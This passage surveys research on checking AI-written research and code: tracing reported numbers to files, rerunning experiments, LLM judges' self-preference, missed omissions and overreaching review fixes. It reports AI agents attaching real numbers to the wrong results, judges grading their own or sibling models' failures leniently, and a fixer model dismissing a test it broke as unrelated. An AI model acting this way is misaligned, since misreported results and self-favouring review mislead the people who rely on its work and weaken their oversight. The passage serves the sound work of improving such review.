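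The average of 0.8 seconds was calculated correctly, but from the wrong run. A reviewer that searched the files for "0.8" would find it and might accept it.

In the log, the new version corrected four of the old version's five mistakes on urgent emails and made two new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least as uneven as four to two would happen about 69% of the time. The report can include both counts, but they aren't enough evidence to conclude that the new version is safer.

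### Real numbers attached to the wrong experiment

In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) found that most unsupported numbers in one set of AI-written papers were real values attached to the wrong result. The papers came from a benchmark in which nine AI agents each wrote research papers on 15 open problems and saved all their files. Annotators examined 256 numbers from 18 of the papers, and 211 of these were reported results. The saved files supported 158 of the reported results but not the other 53.

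Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample) appeared in the agent's files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. The other six appeared in no file. That doesn't prove that an agent invented them, since it may have calculated a value while writing without saving it, or quoted an earlier paper.

| What the paper reported | What the number really was |
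|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | A standard deviation from a different experiment |
| A score of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The score of the method it was compared with |
| An average over three runs | The result of a single run |
| A result of 0.1000 | A setting in a configuration file |
| A cost multiplier of 1.57 | A log line recording that a step took 1.57 seconds |

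Checking only that a number appears somewhere in an agent's files is nearly useless, because the files contain so many numbers that almost any value turns up by chance. In the study's two samples, such a check accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers. When the researchers deliberately made reported numbers wrong by changing their final digits, 88% of the altered values still matched a number in the files.

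The same benchmark suggests that settings need checking too. Its judge, a model that graded every paper for integrity, found that the code didn't match the paper's description in 52% of the cases it examined. One paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another reported ten repeated runs when there had been nine. The judge hardly ever found results typed directly into the code.

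### Tracing numbers with a program

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that contains no language model. It compares the words around a number in the paper with the words that label each matching value in the files. If C is the set of words around the number and E is the set of words in the label and file name, the score is:

score = (words in both) / (√(words in either) × √(words in C))

Suppose the sentence has nine relevant words, the label has four, and they share three. Together they have ten different words, so the score is 3 / (√10 × √9), or about 0.32, which is above the checker's minimum of 0.12.

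It then repeats the search with ten slightly different numbers, such as values from 0.4573 to 0.4593 for 0.4583. It certifies the original number only if it scores higher than all ten, which guards against a chance match in files full of similar values.

In one paper, the checker traced an entropy of 0.8749 to a file entry labeled as entropy, with a score of 0.38, and certified it. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11, so the checker did not certify the result. The annotators agreed with both decisions.

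On papers set aside for the final test, 27 of the 29 numbers the checker certified were traceable. Adjusted for sampling, precision was 95% and recall 34%, so the checker certified only about a third of the traceable numbers. A certificate is strong evidence that a number comes from the result it describes, but a missing certificate is weak evidence that it doesn't, because 57% of the uncertified numbers were also traceable. Both annotators were members of the research team, and all the papers came from one benchmark.

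A language model was better than the checker at finding a number's source but worse at noticing a wrong one. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions and file entries as the annotators. On 129 numbers not used to tune any method, it accepted 91 of the 94 traceable ones, while the checker certified 51. But it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers in the full set. Of the 52 numbers that both methods accepted, 51 were traceable.

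A team can therefore use a program to verify the numbers it can check, and use the model to sort the rest for closer inspection. The team can also prevent many of these errors by having the author insert values directly from the result files instead of retyping them. An inserted value can still come from the wrong entry, but the reviewer can see which entry the author used.

### Checking more than the headline numbers

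The benchmark's official judge, GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine agents. It passed 11 of its own 15 papers for integrity, but only 10 of the other 120. This could be self-preference, but Astra's papers also did best on the checker, which certified 76% of their numbers, compared with 63% for OpenAI's other agent and between 8% and 17% for the remaining seven. The checker covered only four of Astra's papers, so this evidence is limited.

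A second judge, Claude Opus 5.5, regraded 30 papers and also found the fewest failures in those by OpenAI's agents. It passed 12 papers, while Astra had passed six. Compared with Astra, it was most lenient toward papers by Anthropic's models, but the difference between developers wasn't statistically significant. The two judges also ran in different software, so the gap may not be due to the models alone.

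Opus 5.5's papers show a weakness of reviewing only the main results. Astra rated them nearly as highly as papers by OpenAI's weaker agent, but the checker certified just 14% of their numbers. Astra had applied only two or three traceability tests to each paper. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that the headline numbers were right but many of the others were not traceable. They treat this as a hypothesis because the checker also misses many sound numbers.

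### Allowing for rounding

Some numbers appear in no file because the author calculated them from others. For such numbers, *From Prose to Properties* (He, Liu and Chen, 2026) describes ARATest, which turns a claim into a fixed test. A model first writes down which quantities the claim compares, in which cases, and how much rounding to allow. Ordinary code then applies the test to the reported tables or to new runs.

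One published paper stated that its method trained a language model 8.4 times as fast as a rival. Its table gave training times of 5,128.3 and 592.1. Each printed value could be off by up to 0.05, so the true ratio lies between:

5,128.25 / 592.15 = 8.660 and 5,128.35 / 592.05 = 8.662

A reported 8.4 could be rounded from anything between 8.35 and 8.45, so rounding can't explain the difference. The 8.4 matches a table in the paper's first version, so the authors probably changed the table and forgot to update the sentence. Readers were unlikely to notice, because 8.4 isn't in the table and they would have had to do the division.

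The same method shows when a reviewer should not object. If a report gives a gain of 21.8 points and the table has 79.1 and 57.3, the subtraction matches. But the difference between two rounded numbers can be off by 0.1, so the table can't confirm the last digit. ARATest calls such cases inconclusive.

He and colleagues applied the tool to 243 claims from 33 sets of research material, most of it from published papers. Only 54 could be translated faithfully and tied to evidence. Of these, 32 held, eight failed and 14 were inconclusive. Most of the other 189 needed a different kind of check, such as a proof.

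Two of the eight failures were errors in published papers that their authors confirmed. One was the 8.4. In the other, the text gave one method's average gain as 3.14 points, but the table gave 2.44. The 3.14 was the average for the paper's other method, so people make this kind of mistake too.

Four of the eight failures came from the material the reviewers were working from. In one, a model had swapped two column headings while converting a paper's tables. A reviewer that finds a mismatch should therefore check the original source before blaming the author.

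The researchers also planted 553 errors in tables from two papers. ARATest caught them all, while GPT-6 Luna caught 342 from the same evidence, and 319 when it could use a calculator. ARATest's advantage is smaller than these counts suggest. In 127 of its 211 misses without the calculator, Luna correctly rejected the claim but pointed to a different discrepancy. ARATest also started from tests that correctly expressed the claims, and writing those tests is the harder part. The researchers warn that passing a test does not guarantee that a claim is correct, because whoever writes the test could leave out the difficult cases.

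### Rerunning research code

Recomputing from saved records can't reveal a problem in the run that produced them, so a reviewer may want to run the experiment again, but often can't. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, found that 83% of 24 systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) or the execution records needed to reproduce a run.

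In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) tested a system of the same name, which reviews research papers, on 300 papers, 28 of which had code. The system completed at least one experiment for 14 of those 28, but it produced a result that bore on a claim in the paper for only eight. FactReview counts a result only if the data, the measure and the model all match those in the claim. It may fix file paths and install missing software, but it may not change the experiment, and it records each repair.

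FactReview accepted 6.8% of the claims that human annotators had found flawed or questionable, compared with 15.3% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Running code made little difference. On the 28 papers with code, the rate was 6.5% with execution and 8.0% without. It mattered more that FactReview checked the experimental design and that a program, instead of the model, decided each verdict from the collected evidence. Across all 300 papers, removing either one raised the rate to over 12%. The annotators had started from claims that FactReview's own software extracted, which may have favored it somewhat.

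A rerun that can't finish is different from one that contradicts the report. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes ReAgent, which compares an AI-written report with its code and then reruns the experiments. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could obtain only 30.66. The full experiment couldn't run because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page, so ReAgent marked the claim as blocked rather than wrong.

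Shen and colleagues tested ReAgent on 96 collections of code written by AI research agents, after excluding another 92, mostly because the data or trained models were unavailable. ReAgent reached the right verdict on both the code and the rerun for 70.8% of the collections. Codex, running on the same model (GPT-5.4), did so for 35.4%. On the code alone, ReAgent was right 78.1% of the time, which is only modestly better than the 70.8% a reviewer would have scored by passing all 96, since 68 had no mismatch. ReAgent found 23 of the 28 collections that had a mismatch.

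Rerunning the experiments reproduced the reported results for 33 collections, but in eight of these the code didn't do what the report described. A reviewer that only reran the experiments would have passed all eight. Comparing the code with the description caught seven of them. Shen and colleagues caution that an experiment may rest on a bad assumption or a poor design even when the report, the code and the results all agree.

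ARATest's new runs found a similar mismatch in a published statistical test. The released code reproduced a recorded result exactly, but the test's paper gives a different value for one of the settings. With that value, the test detected real differences about 4 percentage points less often. ARATest had planned in advance to treat the two values as equivalent if the gap was clearly under 5 points. The 95% confidence interval ran from 3.0 to 5.3 points, so the question of equivalence was left open.

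### When every number is reproducible and the conclusion is wrong

Reproduction repeats a wrong design faithfully. In Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, an AI agent chose its own research questions and wrote five papers. A reviewing agent then reran the analysis behind every first draft. It reproduced the reported numbers each time, and for one paper the regenerated text was identical to the original, byte for byte. It still raised 40 objections, and the most important ones concerned what the numbers meant:

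- One study tested a correction on data that had little to correct, so it was almost bound to find no effect.
- Another got much of its result from the mathematics of its method, whatever the data.
- A third, on changes in the crops that farmers grow, used the same database for the true answers and for the simulated field checks. The checks could never be wrong.
- A fourth opened its summary with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results.
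- The last reported that satellite data improved the matching of similar wetlands. Scrambled satellite data had changed the results by as much, and the summary ignored a rule for such cases that the agent had written before seeing the results.

Recomputing the numbers would not have exposed any of these problems, even with independently written code. The agent accepted all 40 objections in full or in part. It rewrote the conclusion of the wetlands paper to say that the study had not shown a benefit from the satellite data.

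Different models wrote and reviewed the papers. GPT-6.1 Sol wrote them, GPT-6 Astra criticized the research questions beforehand, and Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the drafts. The study doesn't test whether GPT-6.1 Sol would have found the same problems in its own drafts. Fujimura also points out that the reviewer ran the author's code instead of writing its own, and that a successful rerun doesn't validate the underlying labels or the interpretation.

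### Checking the sentence

To avoid anchoring, in the last step the reviewer writes the strongest conclusion that the recomputed number supports before comparing it with the sentence in the report.

A claim can be wrong even if the numbers behind it are correct, often because of what it compares. FactReview examined a paper on generating three-dimensional city scenes, which credited one component with the largest contribution to quality. The paper's own results showed that removing this component worsened the quality score by 4.49, while removing another worsened it by 15.38.

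Sometimes the reviewer has to design a new test to check a sentence. The same paper claimed that written instructions controlled the look of the scene. FactReview ran the program on one scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and both times the program passed identical descriptions to the part that draws the scene. This gave the reviewer a specific reason to doubt the claim, which rerunning the published experiment alone might not have done.

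A sentence can also cover more cases than the numbers do. He and colleagues cite a paper in which one measure predicted a model's accuracy on unfamiliar images better than another did. This held on four sets of images, but on a fifth the first measure did worse, with a correlation of 0.58 against 0.98. The paper's claim was accurate because it named the four sets. A summary that shortened it to "predicts accuracy better on unfamiliar images" would be false, even though each number could still be traced to its source.

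Chen suggests verdicts that distinguish such cases from plain errors, though his only example, about software that manages network traffic, is invented. A claim of shorter delays is "scoped" because the tests succeeded but used artificial traffic. A claim about performance when data is lost is "partial" because one of the comparison programs crashed. A claim that the software works on real 5G networks is "unsupported" because nobody tested it there. With these labels, the author knows whether to narrow the sentence, finish the experiment or delete the claim.

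## Where same-model review still fails

Fresh contexts, independent derivation, re-execution and recomputed numbers each help with some faults but not others. The table shows what each measure does on its own.

| Fault | Fresh context | Independent derivation | Re-execution | Recomputing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milder judgment of work in the model's own conversation | Removes | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
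| Preference for the model's own style and answers | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Anchoring on the author's answer | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Reduces |
| Slips that the model rarely repeats | Reduces | Removes | Reduces | Reduces |
| Misreadings of the task that the model repeats | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| A program that doesn't do what its author believes | Reduces | Reduces | Removes | Leaves |
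| A number that doesn't match its raw data | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves | Removes |
| A conclusion that the numbers don't support | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
| Misjudged clarity, importance or design | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
| Omissions | Leaves | Reduces | Leaves | Leaves |
| Well-argued errors by a strong author | Leaves | Reduces | Reduces | Leaves |
| False alarms | Leaves | Can add more | Reduces | Reduces |

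"Removes" means that little of the fault remains where the measure applies. For example, re-execution exposes a faulty program only on the inputs that someone tries. "Reduces" means that the measure removes anywhere from a few percentage points to most of the fault. The marks combine results from different models and tasks, and some are based on reasoning alone.

### Judgments with nothing to run

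A reviewer can't run a program to check whether a manual is clear, a finding is important or a design is good. Many teams split such a judgment into a rubric, a list of criteria that the reviewer marks as met or not met. This makes the verdict easier to inspect, but the reviewer may still favor its own work.

Pombal and colleagues used HealthBench, which has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people, to test whether models favor their own answers when judging. They had no answer key, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges from different model families and adjusted for each judge's general strictness. GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points too high on a 100-point scale, enough to change a ranking of leading models, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own nearly 11 points too high. Llama 4 Maverick showed no such bias. These figures probably understate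 the bias, because the vote included a judge from each model's own family.

GPT-5's bias toward itself is therefore modest on average but varies with the criterion. Across the judges, self-preference was strongest for criteria about communication, emergency referrals and global health, and weak for criteria about following instructions, which are easier to verify. It was also stronger when the criterion described a fault to avoid than when it described a quality to achieve.

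More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. On a test of instruction-following, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged 84% of criteria correctly at its default setting and 92% with high reasoning effort. But at the default setting it passed its own failures about as often as those of unrelated models (a ratio of 0.98), and with high effort it passed its own 1.63 times as often. Among the open models, self-preference was much worse when judges compared two answers side by side, so a reviewer should judge its own model's work one answer at a time, against written criteria.

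Models' judgments of importance are unstable even without self-preference. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had two successive models of one family grade the importance of medical details. The models' agreement was 0.18 out of 1, barely above chance. Two models from different families, given written definitions of each grade, reached 0.66. The models and the items also differed between the two comparisons, so the definitions may not explain all of the improvement.

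Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, measured how well LLM judges decide whether long work by AI agents meets a single criterion. People labeled 2,458 cases, each pairing a criterion with a research report or the record of a coding session. The best judges reached a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on reports and 89.4% on coding sessions, about the same as the human annotators before they settled their disagreements. The judges had rarely written the work they judged, so these results provide little evidence about self-preference.

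The remaining errors were mainly of two kinds:

- Partial satisfaction: the judge takes a fragment of evidence as proof that the work meets the whole criterion. In one example, an assistant had instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. It refused to reveal a key but cited the rule. The judge had to say whether the assistant had kept its instructions private, and it answered yes because the assistant had refused.
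- Requirement expansion: the judge adds conditions that the criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording, and fails the work for not meeting them.

The same judge can be too lenient on one kind of work and too strict on another. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as requirements when it judged coding sessions, but accepted incomplete reasoning in research reports. Stricter instructions raised the score of a weaker judge, Qwen3.5-27B, by 11.8 points on coding sessions but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a team has to test its judging instructions on the model it uses.

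Judges were also more reliable when they checked one criterion at a time. With four or five criteria in a single call, every model tested did worse on coding sessions, often by more than ten points. A majority vote of three to five helped, but further votes added little because they can't correct an error the judge makes every time.

A team can sometimes test whether a manual is clear, rather than ask for an opinion, by giving a new session only the manual and having it carry out the procedure. A failure points to a specific passage. Success is weaker evidence that the manual is clear, because the model may already know things that a human reader would have to learn from it.

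### Omissions

An omission leaves no wrong sentence for a reviewer to notice. Fox and colleagues studied this in software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. They built 500 pairs of notes, each a complete note and a flawed copy. In 298 pairs, the flawed copy lacked a fact that the transcript established. In the other 202, it contained something added or altered.

Eight versions of a judge read the transcript and the note. When the flaw was an addition or alteration, the judges scored the flawed copy below the complete one in 79% to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When it was an omission, they did so in only 50% to 63%, where chance is 50%. In practice a reviewer sees only one note, and none of the eight versions flagged notes with omissions reliably more often than complete ones at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Asking eight times and replacing verdicts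 with scores changed how many notes the judges flagged, but did little to help them tell notes with omissions from complete ones. Having a program rewrite the prompt didn't help either, under the same tight limit on reasoning.

The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal in another experiment, in which Park, Deng and colleagues (2025, *Critical or Compliant?*) had models look for flaws in written reasoning about moral situations shown in images.

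| Prompt | Omissions found | Flawless reasoning wrongly flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 55.5% |
| List of error types to look for | 79% | 20% | 79.5% |
| Request to look for omissions | 90% | 50% | 70% |

Naming omissions as one type of error more than doubled detection without raising false alarms. Asking only about omissions caught even more, but the judge then objected to half of the flawless arguments. The prompt may have helped more here than in the medical study because a short argument has few places where a step could be missing, while a consultation contains dozens of facts that could be left out. Neither study tested this explanation.

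Running the same review again is a poor way to catch omissions. The judge reviewed 50 pieces of reasoning, each with an omission, five times each. It found the omission in only 28.4% of calls and missed 58% of the omissions in all five. It found contradictions in every call.

Human readers don't clearly do better. Park and colleagues showed similar reasoning to 800 people, who noticed 39% of omissions and 69% of contradictions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught only a quarter to a third of omissions and a similar share of factual errors.

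### What a checklist adds

A checklist replaces the question "is anything missing?" with a series of questions about whether a particular thing is there. Fox and colleagues built a reviewer around this idea:

1. The model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note.
2. A second pass removes duplicates and facts the transcript doesn't support, and grades how serious it would be to leave out each of the others.
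3. The model checks whether each fact is in the note.
4. The system flags the note if a critical fact is missing, and names the fact.

This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts first, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9% with 6.2% false alarms, at about a tenth of the cost per note. The best ordinary judge that gave scores caught 8.3% with 6.5% false alarms. The checklist made a large difference, but even the single prompt missed nearly two-thirds of the flawed notes. Both methods failed when the missing fact also appeared elsewhere in the note, for instance when the summary mentioned a finding that the examination section no longer recorded.

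The researchers built their test by listing facts, as the method does, which may have favored the method. A simpler checklist with different prompts separated flawed from complete notes about equally well, which counts against that objection. A physician also sided with the checklist on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary judge, but that physician was one of the researchers.

A checklist needs importance grades for its items. The simpler checklist, which had about 62 ungraded facts per consultation, flagged 98.7% of the complete notes because no real note repeats everything people said.

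### Who should write the checklist

When a source document exists, a session that has seen it but not the artifact can write the list. In the medical study, a model that extracted facts this way recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had recorded for the same consultations. If the author writes the list, the list will probably omit whatever the author forgot in the work.

Models are worse at listing every item that fits a rule than at judging whether a given item fits. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as having at least eight letters. Without reasoning, GPT-5.1 reached an F1 of 0.93 when it judged the words one at a time, but only 0.67 when it listed all the words that met the rule. With reasoning, it reached 0.98 on the list. Small models also scored between 0.98 and 1.00 when they wrote the rule as a short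 program and the researchers ran it.

A reviewer should therefore have room to reason before it writes a checklist, and should write a program wherever a rule defines the items. Many lists, such as the risks a safety report should mention, have no such rule. For those, a person who knows the subject can help most by asking what is missing. Rereading the items isn't enough, because models that checked finished lists found planted extra items six to seven times as often as planted omissions.

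### Well-argued errors by strong authors

A weak author's mistakes often show up as contradictions in its work. In the shop example, it might charge $72 in the code and write $70 in the comment above it, and a reviewer would notice the mismatch without knowing the rule. A strong author that misreads the rule writes $72 in the code, the comment and the tests, and includes a convincing explanation of why the voucher comes off first, so the reviewer has no mismatch to notice.

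*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect by having 15 models solve problems and then review all the solutions. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics answers by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly every reviewer rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the author model was stronger, in mathematics, general knowledge and logic. Harder problems don't fully explain the decline, because the study used only problems that every author model had got wrong at least once. The 17% may also partly reflect similarities between the two models, since both come from the Qwen family.

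A separate analysis found that stronger author models made fewer surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. When they made an early mistake, such as missing a case, the rest of the argument was consistent with it.

A better reviewer did not solve the problem. Filtering the answers of strong author models through GPT-4o raised accuracy by at most about 10 points, and the far smaller Qwen2.5-7B raised it nearly as much. These models are well behind current ones, but when the same model writes and reviews, each new model that is a better reviewer is also a more convincing author.

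Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, suggest that some of the persuasiveness comes from training. They had three judges assess answers to school mathematics problems from an open model, Tulu 3.1 8B, at different stages of its training. Among the wrong answers that were hard to recognize as wrong without the accompanying explanation, the judges rejected 71.7% after the model had learned from example answers, but 60.2% after it was trained on which answers people prefer. The researchers think the preference training made the explanations of wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues to the errors.

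Explanations did not help human readers either. In a test with 19 students, accuracy was 83.6% when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation, a difference too small to mean much.

Rewording the explanations or adding honest statements of confidence did not make errors easier to spot, but two methods that added new information did. For mathematics, the model compared its solution with other attempts and included the inconsistencies in the explanation. For factual questions, an outside fact-check supplied the missing evidence. The mathematics method is a form of independent derivation and has the same limit.

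### False alarms that make correct work worse

Reviewers also reject correct work, and the reasons they give can sound reasonable. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) sorts the reasons for which models rejected correct code:

- requirements that the task never stated
- extreme cases that the task did not ask the code to handle
- crashes that nothing in the code supports
- complaints about speed, style or rounding that have no bearing on the task
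- boundary errors that aren't there

Reviewers sometimes reject correct work because of mistakes in their own attempts at the task. Zhou and colleagues noticed that reviewers often solve a problem themselves and compare the results. In 39.1% of the wrongful rejections the team examined on hard problems, the reviewer's solution contained a mistake.

Even a valid review comment can do damage if the fix goes too far. Imbue's *How AI code review can make correct code worse* (2026) describes an experiment on real repairs to Python software in which one agent wrote the repair, another reviewed it and a third, the fixer, dealt with the review comments. Each worked in a separate environment without the others' conversations. Hidden tests scored the code before and after the review, and the average score across all tasks didn't change significantly.

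To isolate the damage from review, Imbue took 15 tasks in which the first agent's code already passed every test. The reviewer raised issues in eight. In six it asked for more tests, and in two it reported logic errors or possible crashes. After the fixers addressed the comments, the result was worse on one task. With only 15 tasks, the true rate of damage could be anywhere from well under 1% to about 30%.

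Few of the comments were strictly false alarms, since asking for tests is reasonable. The harm came from what Imbue calls overreach. In one case, Claude Opus had correctly fixed the way a web browser reads color values, and the reviewer asked for tests. Claude Sonnet, a weaker model, added them but also rewrote the rounding code. An existing test then failed, and Sonnet dismissed the failure as unrelated to its changes.

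More detailed comments led to larger changes, especially by the weaker fixer, in 64 trials across 16 tasks:

| Fixer | Review comments | Average lines changed | Most lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Full | 11 | 58 |
| Opus | Summary | 9 | 52 |
| Sonnet | Full | 46 | 343 |
| Sonnet | Summary | 19 | 160 |

In one task, the reviewer reported a memory leak, a typing error and some unused code. Sonnet changed four lines when it was given a summary, and the score stayed at 16 of 17 tests, but when it was given the full comments it changed 113 lines across eight files and the score fell to 8. Imbue found that letting the fixer skip an issue when it wasn't confident eliminated such large drops for Sonnet and made little difference to Opus.

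The experiment used more than one model. When a model repairs its own work, the fixer is at least as strong as the author, so overreach is probably less common, though Opus also changed up to 58 lines. A team can limit the damage by rerunning every test that passed before the repair and rejecting changes that the comment did not call for. Review is still worth having because, in another task, it led to the repair of a real fault with all four combinations of fixer and comment length, raising the score from 22 to 23 out of 23.

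### Whether a sibling model counts as an outside reviewer

An outside reviewer can be a person, a model from another developer or a measured outcome. A team limited to one supplier can use a sibling, another model of the same family, but Lu and colleagues found that reviews within a family produced smaller gains than reviews across families. Pombal and colleagues found similar leniency toward siblings on programming tests. The table shows how often a reviewer approved failed attempts, relative to its rate for unrelated models, which is set to 1.

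| Reviewer | Its own failures | Its sibling's failures | Sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.15 | 11.91 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.97 | 8.95 | GPT-5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.78 | 1.62 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.71 | 1.70 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

GPT-5 was less lenient toward its sibling than toward itself, but it still passed roughly 22% of its sibling's failures, compared with about 1.9% of unrelated models' failures. The two Claude models treated each other's failures almost exactly like their own. GPT-OSS-120B was more lenient toward GPT-5's failures than toward its own, perhaps because a stronger model's errors are harder to see. A sibling may still be worth using as a reviewer if it is the more capable model, but it isn't very independent of the model that wrote the work.

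A model from another developer is a better reviewer, though its errors also overlap with those of the model that wrote the work. Peng and colleagues found that the mistakes of three leading judges from different developers overlapped by 16% on research reports and 21% on coding sessions. By comparison, two judges that each err at random on a tenth of the cases would overlap by about 5% on this kind of measure.

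Errors seem to overlap most where a model is most confident. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge. On 84 of one decision model's most confident errors, the language models gave the same answer in 96% of their verdicts, compared with about 50% expected from their general habits. Part of that agreement would be justified if some of the reference labels were wrong.

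### Where to spend a little outside review

Outside review is most useful on tasks that the same-model reviewer can't do itself, and a team can find these tasks cheaply. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested judges that had to write their own answer before judging. Each judge first tried each programming task three times, and hidden tests scored the attempts. On a task about time intervals, the more expensive judge succeeded once, and it had praised a bug resembling its own mistake. The cheaper judge succeeded every time and was not misled by the bug. Neither judge ever solved a task about durations, and answering first made the judging worse on that task. The attempts cost about 3 pence in total for one judge and 15 for the other.

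That leaves the question of where a person or other outsider should look, and the evidence is uneven.

The case for checking the specification rests mostly on reasoning. If the model misreads the task, every later check can repeat the misreading. Another model may be a poor substitute for the person who set the task. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) found that off-the-shelf language models consistently failed to notice incorrect or unnecessary engineering requirements. None of the studies of specifications or code review cited here measured how many later errors a person prevents by reading the specification first.

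The evidence is strongest for the oracle. Chen and colleagues had models write tests from short descriptions of programs, and the tests rejected 58% to 92% of correct solutions. The researchers then discarded every set of tests that rejected one solution already known to be correct. Only 5% to 39% of the sets remained, and these rejected at most 5% of correct solutions. This false rejection rate was somewhat higher for solutions by less closely related models.

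Most of the discarded tests were worth saving, because the models had usually chosen sensible inputs and then miscalculated the expected outputs. When the researchers replaced each wrong output with the one from the known-correct program, the share of usable sets from one model rose from 21% to 69%, and those sets still rejected about 95% of wrong solutions. A team rarely has a correct program, and a single verified example is weaker evidence. In the shop, though, one trustworthy receipt would expose the $72 error.

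Results on the choice of checks are mixed. Those good inputs were for short, self-contained functions, while the models in Shi and colleagues' study neglected unusual inputs to complex Java code. On web tasks, Andrade and colleagues got better reviews from criteria the model wrote than from the benchmark's human-written ones. An outsider who knows how the work fails in practice can probably add more by naming a few missing cases than by writing the whole list of checks.

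For the final interpretation, the one encouraging example is Fujimura's study, but it had no same-model review for comparison.

Measuring the outcome can settle some of these questions better than either kind of reviewer. In Andrade and colleagues' web tasks, feedback from a script that checked the result helped the agent about twice as much as the model's best review. If a report recommends a new way of sorting customer emails, one could similarly test it on a small share of the mail and count how many messages reach the wrong department.
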